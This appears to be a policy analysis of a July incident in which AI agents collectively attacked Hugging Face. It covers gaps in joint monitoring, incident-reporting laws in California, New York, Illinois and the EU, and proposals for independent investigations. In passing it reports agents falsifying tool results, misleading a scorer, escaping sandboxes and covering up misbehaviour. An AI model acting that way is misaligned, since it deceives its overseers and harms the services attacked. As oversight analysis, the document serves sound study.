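If the supplier turns out to be a fraud, the company can stop its own agent and ask others to act. A payment provider may be able to help, since Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the seller and the banks recognise purchases made by agents. But nobody can halt every agent involved. The report finds that the operators of different services have no forum for agreeing on a joint shutdown, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that interrupted other people's business to stop an attack.

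Joint monitoring has the same difficulty, because no platform handles all the agents' traffic. Possible substitutes include pooling data from volunteers and drawing statistical conclusions from partial records, but these methods are at an early stage. Reid and colleagues offer their controls as options and do not estimate how many attacks each would catch. They also describe parts of their account of this tier as hypothetical, including the idea that agents may come to build and control the services that other agents rely on.

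### What the law requires

The report also finds that companies rarely publish failures they discover internally, so the public databases contain mostly dramatic cases that were already in the news. Reporting laws could help. The most relevant are three American state laws and the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Does it cover models used only internally? | Does it require joint monitoring of agents? |
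|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Yes | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | Yes | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (annual audits from 2028) | 72 hours | Yes | Probably not |
| European Union, AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | Apparently not | Not among the reported duties |

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) and New York's amended RAISE Act, *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), both apply to a developer that has trained a sufficiently large model, whether or not it has released one. Their provisions on safety frameworks and incident reports require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months.

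A developer could decide that it needs group-level monitoring to manage these risks, but neither law's provisions on frameworks and reporting require this. A developer that promised such monitoring in its published framework would have to carry it out. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, so a cautious legal department might prefer to promise less.

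Both laws also define a reportable incident narrowly. It generally has to involve death or injury, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

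It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not to elicit deception of OpenAI, and some agents falsified tool results and tried to mislead the scorer. But OpenAI and the state could disagree about whether that behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If an attack were spread over several developers' models, it could also be unclear whether each model had contributed "materially" to the harm, as required, because each might have done only a small part.

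A shorter reporting deadline wouldn't have helped much in July. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after its agents first obtained Hugging Face's internal data, and disclosed the incident the next day. California's deadline runs from discovery, so a developer with poor monitoring can report long after an incident and still meet it. New York's deadline can also start when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York's law doesn't specify how this applies if the facts are spread over several transcripts that nobody has read together.

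California's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from developers and the public, so it might notice that two companies had described parts of the same attack. But a report need only include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state publishes only anonymised totals, so a company whose agents had taken part would be unlikely to find out from another company's report.

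From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to assess their compliance and the internal controls meant to ensure it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* contrasts this with California and New York, where developers only have to describe how they use outside assessors. An Illinois auditor could discover that a developer isn't running the monitors it promised, but may have no grounds to object if the developer promised only to monitor each agent separately.

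Illinois also requires regular summaries of risks from internal use, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Skadden describes the law as otherwise broadly similar to those of California and New York, so it is unlikely to require joint monitoring of agents.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act obliges providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents and secure their models and infrastructure. The Next Web points out that these duties begin when a provider places a model on the market. OpenAI never released the research model that ran most of the attacking agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the duties might have covered that model's part in the attack if OpenAI had already released it in Europe.

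All three state laws apply to developers of large models. The server buyer, the marketplace and the supplier have no duties under these laws unless they also train such models, although they may hold the records an investigator would need.

### The case for independent investigations

METR wants AI companies to keep a systematic record of incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in a May 2026 report based partly on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The incidents included escapes from sandboxes, invented results and attempts to cover up misbehaviour.

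METR wants investigators to establish whether instances colluded, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and which parts of their training led to the behaviour. To do this, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also ask for versions of a model trained without certain data. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model behind the July attack, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover its training.

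Being able to run the models would especially help investigators study distributed attacks. They could recreate the conditions, see how often agents form a group, and compare how well separate and joint monitoring detect it. They couldn't learn this from even complete transcripts of a single incident.

According to The Decoder, METR addresses its proposal to the companies and does not call for a law. Because investigations would rely on consent, a company can refuse one when it has most to hide, while a company that cooperates risks embarrassment that its competitors avoid. METR also has an interest in the outcome, since it is one of the few organisations that do this work.

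The case for giving investigators legal power to demand records is even stronger when several organisations hold the evidence. In July, the agents left traces at OpenAI, Hugging Face, a cloud computing company and an outside storage service. OpenAI could let investigators read its own records, but not those of the other three. An investigator with legal powers could require all four to hand over their records, and could then combine the evidence.

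Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to go further and make companies publish what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Some American states are meanwhile using their existing powers. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, weeks after 15 states told the company to preserve its documents. A subpoena can force a company to hand over records, but state lawyers may be more interested in whether the company broke the law than in why its agents cooperated.

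### Confidentiality, security and privacy

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of these records private. Training data and unreleased models are trade secrets, and a transcript of a successful attack may contain working passwords and instructions that others could reuse. A combined set of records from several companies would also be a tempting target for hackers.

Customers' privacy is also a concern when agents work for the public, because the agents' transcripts may contain emails, contracts or medical details, some of which may be about people who never used the agent. In one study that Reid and colleagues cite, models summarising meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, even when explicitly told to protect it. Once such information passes to another company, the first company can't take it back.

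These objections apply much more strongly to publishing transcripts, as Delangue proposes, than to letting a few investigators read them under strict rules. California and New York already make a similar distinction for safety documents. A developer may remove sensitive passages from the public version but must keep the removed information for five years. Investigators could likewise read the originals and publish a report that leaves out the passwords, customer data and details of the attack.

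Compulsory investigation could lead companies to keep fewer transcripts if they expect outsiders to read them. The Californian and New York provisions on frameworks and incident reports don't require companies to keep any, so a law that gave investigators access would need to specify which records companies must keep and for how long. That would make investigations more useful, but companies would also store more of their customers' data for longer.
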